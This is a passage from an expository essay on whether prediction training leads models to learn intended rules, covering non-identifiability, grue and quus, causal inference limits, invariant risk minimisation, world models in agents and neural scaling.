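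They prove that in-context learning can be non-identifiable in this sense. They start with a mixture of sources for which earlier work had proved that an ideal predictor learns a task from enough examples in its prompt. They then alter this predictor only on prompts that contain n examples, separated by a special marker, and a final question. On those prompts, they shift a little probability so that the second most likely answer narrowly overtakes the best one. The altered model gives the wrong answer every time, but its excess loss is at most

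log(2/(1 − δ)) · cⁿ,

where δ is the narrow margin between the two answers and c is a number below 1 that limits how likely a training document is to have the marker in each required place. If c is 1/2 and there are 20 examples, the excess loss is about a millionth of a bit for the whole text.

This penalty is much smaller than the 3 bits for failing to solve a murder mystery, and a developer who measured only the loss couldn't detect the failure. The proof shows that we can't infer in-context learning from a low loss alone. But Reizinger and colleagues constructed this model to fail, and nobody has shown that training leads to models like it.

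### The same picture, drawn in different ways

Two networks can also give the same output for every input but have different internal parameters, and so may respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which Transformers with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after training on a new task. Knowing the rule's output for every input is therefore not enough to determine how a network organises the rule for reuse.

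*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows such a difference in networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also display any one neuron's activity across all the pixels as a picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

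One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should produce the next generation. There was no target picture. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with an equivalent architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce error. The two skulls look identical.

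The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network has no symmetry until its final layer. It builds each side of the skull separately, out of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. "Entangled" means changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism and the mechanisms don't interfere with one another.

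Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. They also tested whether the trained network's order was spread across many neurons, but it still looked disorganised when they looked at combinations of neurons and varied many weights together.

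Gradient descent may not be the cause. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it had a fixed picture to match. Picbreeder's visitors probably liked symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull did. The bred network therefore benefited from human preferences that the trained network's error score didn't include.

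#### Are large models fractured too?

This result is hard to extend to large language models. A network that draws one skull would benefit little from a reusable representation of symmetry, but a language model encounters addition in many contexts and could save capacity by using one mechanism for all of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify fractured representations, though they doubt this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce.

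Their evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These are a handful of prompts to models that are now old, and the failures have other explanations. For example, a model with a single mechanism for addition would also give a wrong total if it misread the list of animals.

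More direct evidence points the other way. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small Transformers on the combined output of five hidden processes. At each step, each process produced one of three or four symbols, and the model saw only a number from 0 to 431 that encoded the combination, with nothing to indicate that it had five parts. A model could track all the combinations jointly, which would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, or each process separately, which would take 10.

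The Transformers learned to track the processes separately. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity, compared with 135 for joint tracking. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other in ways that separate tracking couldn't capture, the models still began with separate tracking and added dimensions later, even though separate tracking made their predictions worse.

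So prediction training can produce a factored representation without a human choosing what looks interesting. But the experiment's data divided neatly into parts, and a skull or an encyclopedia may not. The experiment also tested only whether models keep separate things apart, not whether they reuse one mechanism in different contexts.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, suggests that better organisation has practical benefits. The researchers added a small second network to compress the activity of the main network's neurons. Training penalises the main network for activity that the second network can't reconstruct, which encourages regular patterns. The test task was division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. In an ordinary run, a Transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps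 but took about 79,000 to solve new problems, a delay known as grokking. With the added penalty, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps as with the standard method alone. The penalty adds a preference beyond prediction error, so prediction error alone didn't produce the improvement.

### Grue and quus

Even if a network learns the intended rule and organises it well, its data may give no reason to prefer that rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour. In an updated version, an object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have predicted equally well. But they disagree about emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

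A natural objection is that "grue" is an artificial term because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the starting vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that people are right to rely on terms that have a record of use in successful predictions, which appeals to the history of language rather than to anything about emeralds.

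Saul Kripke raised a related problem about meaning in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. You now answer that 68 plus 57 is 125, and Kripke asks what fact about your past shows that you meant plus and not quus.

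*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this to language models, with the training text as the finite record of past use. One reply is that a trained model is a definite function, so it already has a disposition to answer 125 or 5, and anyone can run it to find out. Barman and colleagues respond that the same doubt applies to cases nobody has tried. Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition can't define what counts as correct. His own answer was that a community settles the matter by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues note that a benchmark gives a model only a fixed record of such corrections.

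### Kripke's problem as a test

Kripke's argument applies equally to people who add perfectly well, so it doesn't predict that models will score badly. Barman and colleagues draw the practical lesson that right answers on a fixed set of problems are weak evidence that a model has the rule. They tested whether ten models could write a rule in general form and then apply it to new cases.

One test used 214 pairs of school maths problems. The problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories and numbers. For example, if someone collects *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest for *d* dollars each, the income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The models had to write a formula like this for one problem and use it to solve the other. They also solved the other problem directly.

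Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two open models of different sizes, scored almost the same when solving the problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. In the version with the most extreme numbers, these formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.3%. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems, but it got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers and only 90 with the extreme ones.

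In another test, the models received an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 out of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, and for 39 out of 100 pairs with 35 digits. But only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. The model must often have reached the sum by some method other than the procedure it was given.

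These results support the lesson about right answers better than they support the claim that the models lack the rules. A model that writes (a − b − c)d and then makes an error with large numbers has found the rule but failed to carry it out, as many people would without a calculator. A model that had learned something like quus would instead fail abruptly on numbers beyond those it was trained on. Barman and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to add numbers up to a certain length, which were almost perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. But the way the models mark positions could also explain the pattern, as it probably does for the Transformers of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which also collapsed on longer sequences.

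Several of the ten models had gone through post-training, so their errors may not come from prediction training. The models named here date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

### Noise that hides an equation

Green and grue fit the existing data equally well. Sometimes, though, the data favour the true rule, but too weakly for anyone to find it. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied this with equations. They chose an equation, calculated its value at random points and added random noise. They then searched for the equation that gave the shortest total description, counting both the equation and the data encoded using it. Under their assumptions, this is also the most probable equation given the data.

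The simplest rival is the claim that the answer is always the same number and that all variation is noise. Suppose the true equation takes Δ more nats to write down and has k adjustable parameters, while the constant has one. With N data points, the additional parameters add about ½(k − 1) ln N nats. In return, the true equation makes the data cheaper to encode, saving roughly NV/(2s²) nats when the noise is large, where V is the variance of the equation's own values and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The constant gives the shorter description when

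NV/(2s²) < Δ + ½(k − 1) ln N.

In an invented case with Δ = 10 and k = 3, a thousand data points are too few once the noise is about 5.4 times as large as the variation in the equation's own values. With four thousand points, the limit is about 10 times. These are best-case estimates, because some other wrong equation may overtake the true one at a lower noise level.

Beyond the limit, no method can identify the true equation from those data alone, because a simpler equation describes them better. In tests with 100 points from one equation, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues always recovered it when the noise was below about 0.6 and almost never when it was above 2. Their predictions were about as accurate as the noise allowed in both ranges, and worse only in between. With enough noise, a learner can therefore predict as well as possible without having the right equation. Standard neural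 networks also reached the best possible accuracy when noise was high, but not when it was low, because they couldn't fill the gaps between data points exactly.

The limit rises with more data, so for any finite amount of noise, a large enough dataset makes the true equation discoverable. A popular account of the work, *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, says that "no machine scientist, ever" could find the equation beyond the limit, which is true only for a dataset of fixed size. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) explains that the evidence grows with every observation while the learner's initial preferences stay fixed. The evidence eventually outweighs those preferences, unless they gave the true equation zero probability.

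More data can't help with grue, or with the language of a's and b's. Mészáros and colleagues show why, using an adaptation of Solomonoff's predictor that separates pretraining from later prompts. As in any Bayesian mixture, an explanation gains or loses weight only through the probability it assigned to the data. If two explanations assigned the data the same probability, the ratio between their weights never changes. A learner that starts by favouring one by 3 to 1 will still favour it by 3 to 1 after a trillion tokens. When the two explanations predict different answers to a prompt, the learner's answers will depend on that initial preference.

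### Undecided in principle, settled in practice

However, every learner favors some of the rules that fit over others, and restricting the candidates can be enough to determine which rule it learns. For example, if two equations built only from addition, multiplication, sines and exponentials agree exactly over a whole interval, they agree everywhere. A learner limited to such equations could therefore never learn quus, which matches addition up to 57 and then gives 5.

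Reizinger and colleagues make a similar reply to their own argument. They compare inductive bias to a prior over models with equal loss, since training reaches some of these models more often than others. The training method may therefore determine a property that the loss leaves open. They also suggest that non-identifiability can be useful when the loss doesn't capture everything people want from a model, because a helpful inductive bias can then lead training to a model with the missing properties.

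The order in which Transformers learn rules offers some evidence of such a bias. When Mészáros and colleagues trained one on the language of a's and b's, it first favoured strings with the right order, and only later those with equal numbers of each letter. They interpret this as a preference for simpler rules, though such a preference may not lead to the true rule.

But the biases of actual networks only partly determine which rule they learn. Transformers with the same architecture and data kept the counting rule on between a third and almost two thirds of illegal prompts, depending on the run. The architecture that was best at matching quantities was the worst at telling odd from even. Barman and colleagues tried six published ways of giving models a better bias for arithmetic. Many extended the range over which the models worked, some by a lot, but performance still collapsed beyond that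 range in every case.

Developers don't have to rely on bias if they can supply examples where the competing rules give different results. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, such examples raised the share of prompts on which the model kept the counting rule from 44% to 83%. But to write them, the researchers first had to know which rules were competing and which one they wanted.

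## The view that causes cannot be learned from observation alone

Adding examples on which two rules disagree can separate the rules only if someone can produce such examples. Researchers in causal inference argue that ordinary records usually don't contain them for questions about causes, no matter how many records there are. To learn what would happen if a variable changed, someone has to change it or already know something about causes.

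### Seeing a value and setting it

Suppose a camera records a lever and a lamp. X is 1 when the lever is down, and Y is 1 when the lamp is lit. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree with probability 0.8. The lever may control the lamp through an unreliable connection, or the lamp may run on a random timer while a guard usually moves the lever to match it. Both arrangements produce the same recordings, so the best possible predictor is the same for both, with a loss of about 1.72 bits per pair.

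The arrangements give different results once a visitor pushes the lever down. The lamp is lit with probability 0.8 if the lever controls it, but the probability stays at 0.5 if the guard was only copying the lamp. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, which researchers write as do(X = 1).

A causal model describes what the data would look like with and without interventions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) builds one from unobserved background factors, each with its probabilities, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from the background factors and some of the other variables. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

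If the lever (X) causes the lamp (Y), the probability of a pair of values is P(x) P(y | x). Pushing the lever down removes P(x), which described how the lever normally moves, and leaves P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8. If Y causes X, the same probability is P(y) P(x | y), and the push removes P(x | y) and leaves P(Y = 1) = 0.5. A hidden clock could also drive both, with the lever and the lamp each following it about 89% of the time.

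| Arrangement | Lamp lit when the lever is seen down | Lamp lit when someone pushes the lever down | Lever down when someone lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever controls lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Guard copies lamp | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden clock drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Prediction training on the recordings can get the first column exactly right. It has no way to choose between the rows.

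### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normally the case. They sort questions into three layers, a scheme they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom layer covers seeing, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The middle layer covers doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The top layer covers imagining, such as whether a headache that went away after I took aspirin would have gone away anyway.

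Their causal hierarchy theorem states that complete data from one layer almost always leave some questions in the layers above unanswered. "Almost always" means that exceptions exist, but a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one. More data from the same layer or more computing power doesn't help, because that layer's data don't contain the missing information.

Experiments have a similar limitation, because even a perfect trial may not show how a treatment affects a particular patient. Suppose such a trial finds that half of all headaches go away within an hour, with or without aspirin. Aspirin may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure the half of patients whose headaches would have lasted and prolong the headaches of the half who would have recovered without it. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

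The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes the general lesson as "no causes in, no causes out", but the causal knowledge that goes in can be modest. Someone who knows that the lamp never affects the lever, and that nothing else affects both, can conclude from the recordings alone that pushing the lever lights the lamp with probability 0.8. Bareinboim and colleagues devote half their work to do-calculus, a set of rules for working out which effects follow from observations once part of the causal structure is known.

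So the theorem applies to observation without assumptions, but every trained network's inductive bias is a set of assumptions. A network could happen to favour the right arrangement but, as with green and grue, the recordings would not justify that preference.

### When the loss favours the wrong rule

The three arrangements have the same loss, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a test in *Invariant Risk Minimization* where the rule that fails on the test images has the lower loss in training. They labelled images of handwritten digits, using 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one set of training images, 90% of the other, and only 10%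 of the test images.

Averaged over equal amounts of both training sets, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, more often than the digit does. A model can achieve a loss of 0.81 bits per image using only the digit, 0.61 using only colour, and 0.51 using both. Training on more such images would therefore make a network rely on colour more confidently. On the test images, the loss of the best rule that uses both rises to about 2 bits, twice the loss from giving both labels equal probability, while the loss of the digit-only rule stays at 0.81.

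Arjovsky and colleagues' small networks behaved as these figures suggest:

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

This complicates the argument that varied data penalise shortcuts by adding to the model's prediction error at each exception. In the training images, the colour rule had exceptions in about 15% of cases, while the intended digit rule had them in 25%. The penalty favours the intended rule only if it has fewer exceptions than competing rules.

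As with the stars and moons, anyone who calls the network brittle has already decided which feature should count. The digit has the same relation to the label in the test as in training, but the relation between the whole coloured image and the label has changed, which is called concept shift.

Colour does so well in training because it is an effect of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues show the same pattern in a chain of three quantities, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

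- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1.

The best prediction of Y from both of the others is

(X₁ + σ² X₂) / (1 + σ²).

With σ² = 10, this gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the effect 0.91. The average squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a rule that uses only the cause. But if someone sets the effect, X₂, to a million, the rule that uses both is wrong by about 900,000, while the rule that uses only the cause is no worse than before.

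Relying on effects to predict their cause is often right. If Y is a disease and X₂ a symptom, a doctor who ignored symptoms would be bad at diagnosis. But the doctor would be wrong to expect that suppressing the symptom cures the patient, or to rely on the symptom for diagnosis after a drug has suppressed it.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this problem may affect some kinds of training more than others. When people label photographs, they look at the picture and then choose a label, so the input causes the answer and the relation between them tends to be stable. When a model predicts one part of its data from another, it may be working backwards from effects to causes, and that relation changes more easily. Language models are trained this second way. In "the streets were wet because it had rained", the effect comes first and the model has to predict the cause.

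#### Rules that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, the method in the second row of the table, looks for features whose best use is the same in both training sets. In one set, 80% of red images have the label 1, and in the other, 90% do. The best use of colour therefore differs between the sets, while the best use of the digit is the same in both.

In practice, it adds a penalty to the usual error:

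Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Rₑ is the error of model Φ in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w scales the model's outputs, which changes how confident its predictions are. A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Changing w would reduce its error in each, so its penalty is above zero. A model that predicts from the digit with 75% confidence has the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

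The method needs to know which environment each example came from, but developers routinely destroy that information by shuffling the data. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that this shuffling is done by people and does not occur in nature. For example, the original handwriting collection behind these images came from different groups of writers under different conditions, and its popular version deliberately mixes them.

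Their guarantees cover only linear models, and in the general case they need more environments as the model gets larger. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version can miss the invariant rule even in simple variants of the coloured digits, such as when colour is the stable feature and the digit is misleading. On benchmarks of real images, methods of this kind have rarely beaten well-tuned ordinary training. The coloured digits are therefore clearer evidence that the loss can favour the wrong rule than of how to fix the problem.

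### A cause missing from the data

One argument holds that even a very large dataset, drawn from every kind of place, would not remove the problem. Its example is people who wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days. Suppose someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.9 in the sun and 0.25 under cloud, and the data record clothes and purchases but not the weather. In a town where 80% of the people seen in shorts are out in the sun, 77% of those in shorts buy ice cream. In a town where 20% of them are out in the sun, only 38% do.

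A model trained on equal numbers of records from both towns learns the average, 57.5%, which is wrong for both. The second town is already in its training data, so more of the same records would only reinforce that estimate. To do better, the model needs either the weather or the town as an input. Its predictions may also lead someone selling ice cream to give away shorts, which would not increase sales.

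Real datasets usually contain more clues than this. A diary entry that mentions shorts may also mention sunscreen, the month or the name of the town, and a network can use these to infer the weather even when the data has no column for it. A mixture predictor does the same when it infers which source a text came from. The argument is therefore strongest where nothing in the input reveals the hidden cause. Even then, the model doesn't necessarily lack the causal fact. It could have learned from other text that hot weather makes people want ice cream, and still use shorts as a clue because they improve its predictions.

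A network can also infer a hidden variable without learning what that variable causes. For example, sunscreen, shorts and ice cream are often bought together, and a network may represent whatever these purchases share. But without interventions or further assumptions, purchase records don't establish whether this shared factor causes the purchases or merely accompanies them.

### When a prediction becomes an action

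The difference between seeing and doing matters most when a system trained to predict starts to act. Suppose a model learns from records of experts who know which of two boxes holds a prize and always open that box. In the records, a person who opens the left box always finds the prize there. A model that imitates the experts but has no information about where the prize is will open the left box half the time. If it treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, it will predict with certainty that the prize is inside.

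The prediction would be correct for an expert's choice, but when the model itself chooses, the chance of finding the prize is 0.5, because P(prize left | left opened) and P(prize left | do(open left)) are different quantities. A language model can make the same mistake when it continues its own text. It may write a guess in the style of a knowledgeable author and then continue as if the author had known the guess to be true.

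Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Old records of loans at ordinary rates don't contain this effect.

### What robustness to interventions requires

A system that kept making good decisions after any intervention would need to represent the interventions' effects correctly. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. They show that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its world.

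The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether the lamp will be lit and wins 1 if it is right. A visitor announces that they will push the lever down with probability q and otherwise switch the lamp off directly. If p is the probability that pushing the lever leaves the lamp lit, the lamp will be lit with probability qp. The best agent bets on "lit" once qp exceeds one half.

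If the lever controls the lamp, p is 0.8 and the agent switches its bet at q = 0.625. If the guard was copying the lamp, p is 0.5 and betting on "lit" is never the better choice. An observer can therefore work out p, and so what the lever does, by varying q, without looking inside the agent. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, a switch at 0.625 only shows that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected.

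They also prove the converse, that for this kind of task, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any such intervention.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe, and with random mixtures of these interventions.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This holds for classification, and also for a doctor's assessment of risk, but not for treatment.
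- The best decision must sometimes depend on the state of the environment.
- The theorem covers almost all tasks rather than all, since in finely balanced cases a variable can matter without ever changing the best decision.

The agent is told which intervention has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that coped without being told would also cope if told. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment there, so to make good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

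The first assumption is very demanding, and no deployed system is known to meet it. A system that copes with a few kinds of shift may have only a small part of the causal model. The theorem also shows only that the causal model can be recovered from the agent's decisions, not that the agent stores it in any recognisable form.

The theorem doesn't show that prediction training can never produce a causal model, because it describes what a robust agent has learned, regardless of how it learned it. Richens and Everitt also point out that training on many tasks may create an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent still can't learn one that its training data and assumptions leave undetermined.

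Data from changed conditions can sometimes reveal causes, even if the learner doesn't make the changes. Suppose someone adjusts the lamp's timer so the lamp is lit 90% of the time. If the guard copies the lamp, the lever will now be down 74% of the time. If the lever's position doesn't depend on the lamp, it will still be down half the time. A model that only sees recordings of the lever could tell these two cases apart, provided it knows that the change was made to the lamp.

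### Agents with many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in a world that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect what happens next. Here a world model means the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that an observer can then recover each probability with an error of at most

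√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 when goals have up to 51 steps and about 0.02 when they have up to 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle very long goals must have an accurate world model, even if it often fails.

The method again relies on forced choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when the agent pushes it. An observer tells the agent it can succeed either by turning left first and then having the door open on at most k of 50 pushes, or by turning right first and having it open on more than k. The agent can't influence the count, so its first turn shows which outcome is more likely. If it switches from right to left as k rises past about 30, the door opens on about 60% of pushes.

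Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. The result for partly random agents requires them to succeed more than half as often as the best agent.

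Long goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal without any world model that an observer could extract. Such an agent only has to choose the best action. If it presses button A rather than button B, an observer learns only that A is at least as likely to work as B. A might work almost always or almost never.

This result does not apply directly to next-token prediction, although that also looks only one step ahead. Log loss scores probabilities rather than choices, so a model with no excess loss assigns the right probability to every next token and therefore has an exact predictive model of its text. The causal hierarchy theorem leaves open whether it also has an exact predictive model of the world, including what would happen if someone acted.

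The two results about agents also differ in how much causal knowledge the agent needs. An agent that knows what its actions lead to can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which of two things that change together causes the other. It needs to know that only if someone might intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

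### Experiments that other people wrote down

The theorem about observation applies less directly to language models than it may seem, because much of the text they passively receive describes interventions. Medical journals report randomised trials, programmers describe which change fixed a fault, and cooks explain what happens if the oven is too hot. A sentence reporting that researchers pushed the lever 1,000 times and the lamp lit 800 times gives any reader information from the middle layer. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments.

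*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the view of Willig and colleagues that language models merely recite causal facts from their training text and can't be expected to generalise them. Recitation would be enough for facts that the text covers well, but it would fail for a new machine or disease that nobody has written about yet.

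### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested such a new case by asking whether an agent could learn how to experiment by imitating an expert, and then discover causes absent from its training. They argue that this is possible in principle. A simple strategy, such as changing each variable in turn, is easy to copy because it doesn't depend on what the causes are. Once the agent has carried it out, the results contain everything it needs to choose the best action.

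In the main experiment, five variables, A to E, affected one another according to a causal model randomly generated for each episode. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It was trained only to predict the expert's actions, without any reward. D never affected E during training, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to increase E.

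The agent achieved close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the best result or choosing the variable most correlated with the target, could explain this. The agent's choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of these strategies. In another version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

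Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could also apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning. Explanations helped the other agents too. In some training data, two features always went together, so the right answer could have depended on either. Agents that also learned to predict a written explanation picked the intended feature.

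These results don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. The agents discovered the new causes by intervening during the test, and watching without intervening was not enough. Prediction had taught them how to intervene, which let them collect the missing data. The expert's records were also full of interventions, unlike the camera's recordings of the lever. Lampinen and colleagues also note that Kosoy and colleagues found that imitation performed poorly on a related task.

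A model that has learned to experiment still needs something to experiment on. If it has to answer a question about the lever from a recording alone, knowing how to run a trial won't give it the answer, though it could recommend running one.

### Does scale reduce causal confusion?

Models trained by imitation are prone to a well-known failure called causal confusion, in which a model bases its actions on something that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. In a standard example, a network learns to drive from recordings that show a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver has just been braking, and drivers usually brake for several moments in a row, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. As a result, it may never start braking.

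In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) report that larger networks and datasets reduce this problem. They began with a toy version in which the network saw whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on a moment before, and three random numbers. The expert braked exactly when there was an obstacle. They measured how much more likely the network was to brake when there was an obstacle but the brake had been off than when there was no obstacle but the brake had been on. Every network with at least one non-linear layer came close to the correct rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the task.

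Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games, using up to about 7,000 hours of recorded human play. The models predicted the player's next action from the screen and the player's previous actions. Because players hold a key down for many frames, a model can often predict the next action correctly by copying the previous one, without using the screen. To measure how much the models depended on the screen, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of actions unchanged and calculated how much the predictions changed. Larger models generally depended more on the screen, as did models trained on more data, except when data were very scarce.

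In the toy problem, the obstacle predicted the expert's braking perfectly and the light sometimes predicted it wrongly, so the correct rule had the lower loss. More data and training should therefore help there, whereas reducing the loss on the coloured digits makes the network worse.

The score for the video games is also narrower than the title suggests, because it measures only whether a model uses the screen, not whether it uses the right part. A driving model that relied on a brake light visible in the picture would score well. Yue and colleagues found that the score kept rising after models began to overfit, and concluded that reliance on the screen and good generalisation don't always go together.

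Yue and colleagues' dataset wasn't entirely passive either. Under 1% of it came from sessions in which a trained model played until it got stuck and a person took over to correct it. They collected these because a model gets into situations that good players avoid, so recordings of good players don't show how to get out of them.

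## The view that a rule's worth is not a matter of prediction

Yue and colleagues recorded people rescuing a stuck model because they judged that skill worth learning. Average prediction error does not include that judgement. Some philosophers of explanation see this as the main gap in learning by prediction. In their view, a model could have every true rule, including the causal ones, and still have no way to identify which are worth knowing.

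### How much a rule lowers the loss

Learning a rule lowers the average loss by the number of bits the rule saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies. If a spelling habit saves 0.5 bits on one token in 1,000, and a physical law saves 3 bits on one token in 10 million, the habit lowers the average loss by 0.0005 bits per token and the law by 0.0000003. Learning the habit reduces the loss about 1,700 times as much, although the law saves six times as many bits each time it applies.

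These frequencies describe the training text, not the world. Gravity acts on everything all the time, but few sentences depend on its exact strength. The calculation also leaves out consequences. If a model gives the right drug dose and the right adjective the same low probability, the two mistakes add equally to the loss. Epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure, doesn't rank rules by importance either, because it counts structure regardless of what anyone wants to use it for.

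Log loss rewards breadth to some extent. If the law helps with a thousand topics, each as rare as the first, and the network uses one mechanism for all of them, the law reduces the loss more than half as much as the spelling habit does. But only topics in the training text count. If the law would also solve a problem nobody has written about, that does not reduce the loss any further.

### Rare rules come later

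A defender of prediction can reply that a model eventually learns the common rules. Once it has learned the spelling habit, for example, that rule can't reduce its loss any further, so further progress has to come from rarer rules.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made this idea precise. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, that a network either has a piece or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first. The piece in position k on the list helps with a share of tokens proportional to

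k^(−(α+1)).

If every piece saves the same number of bits when it helps, a network with the first n pieces has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia language models. At that value, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many pieces, so nearly everything a model could still learn is a rare rule.

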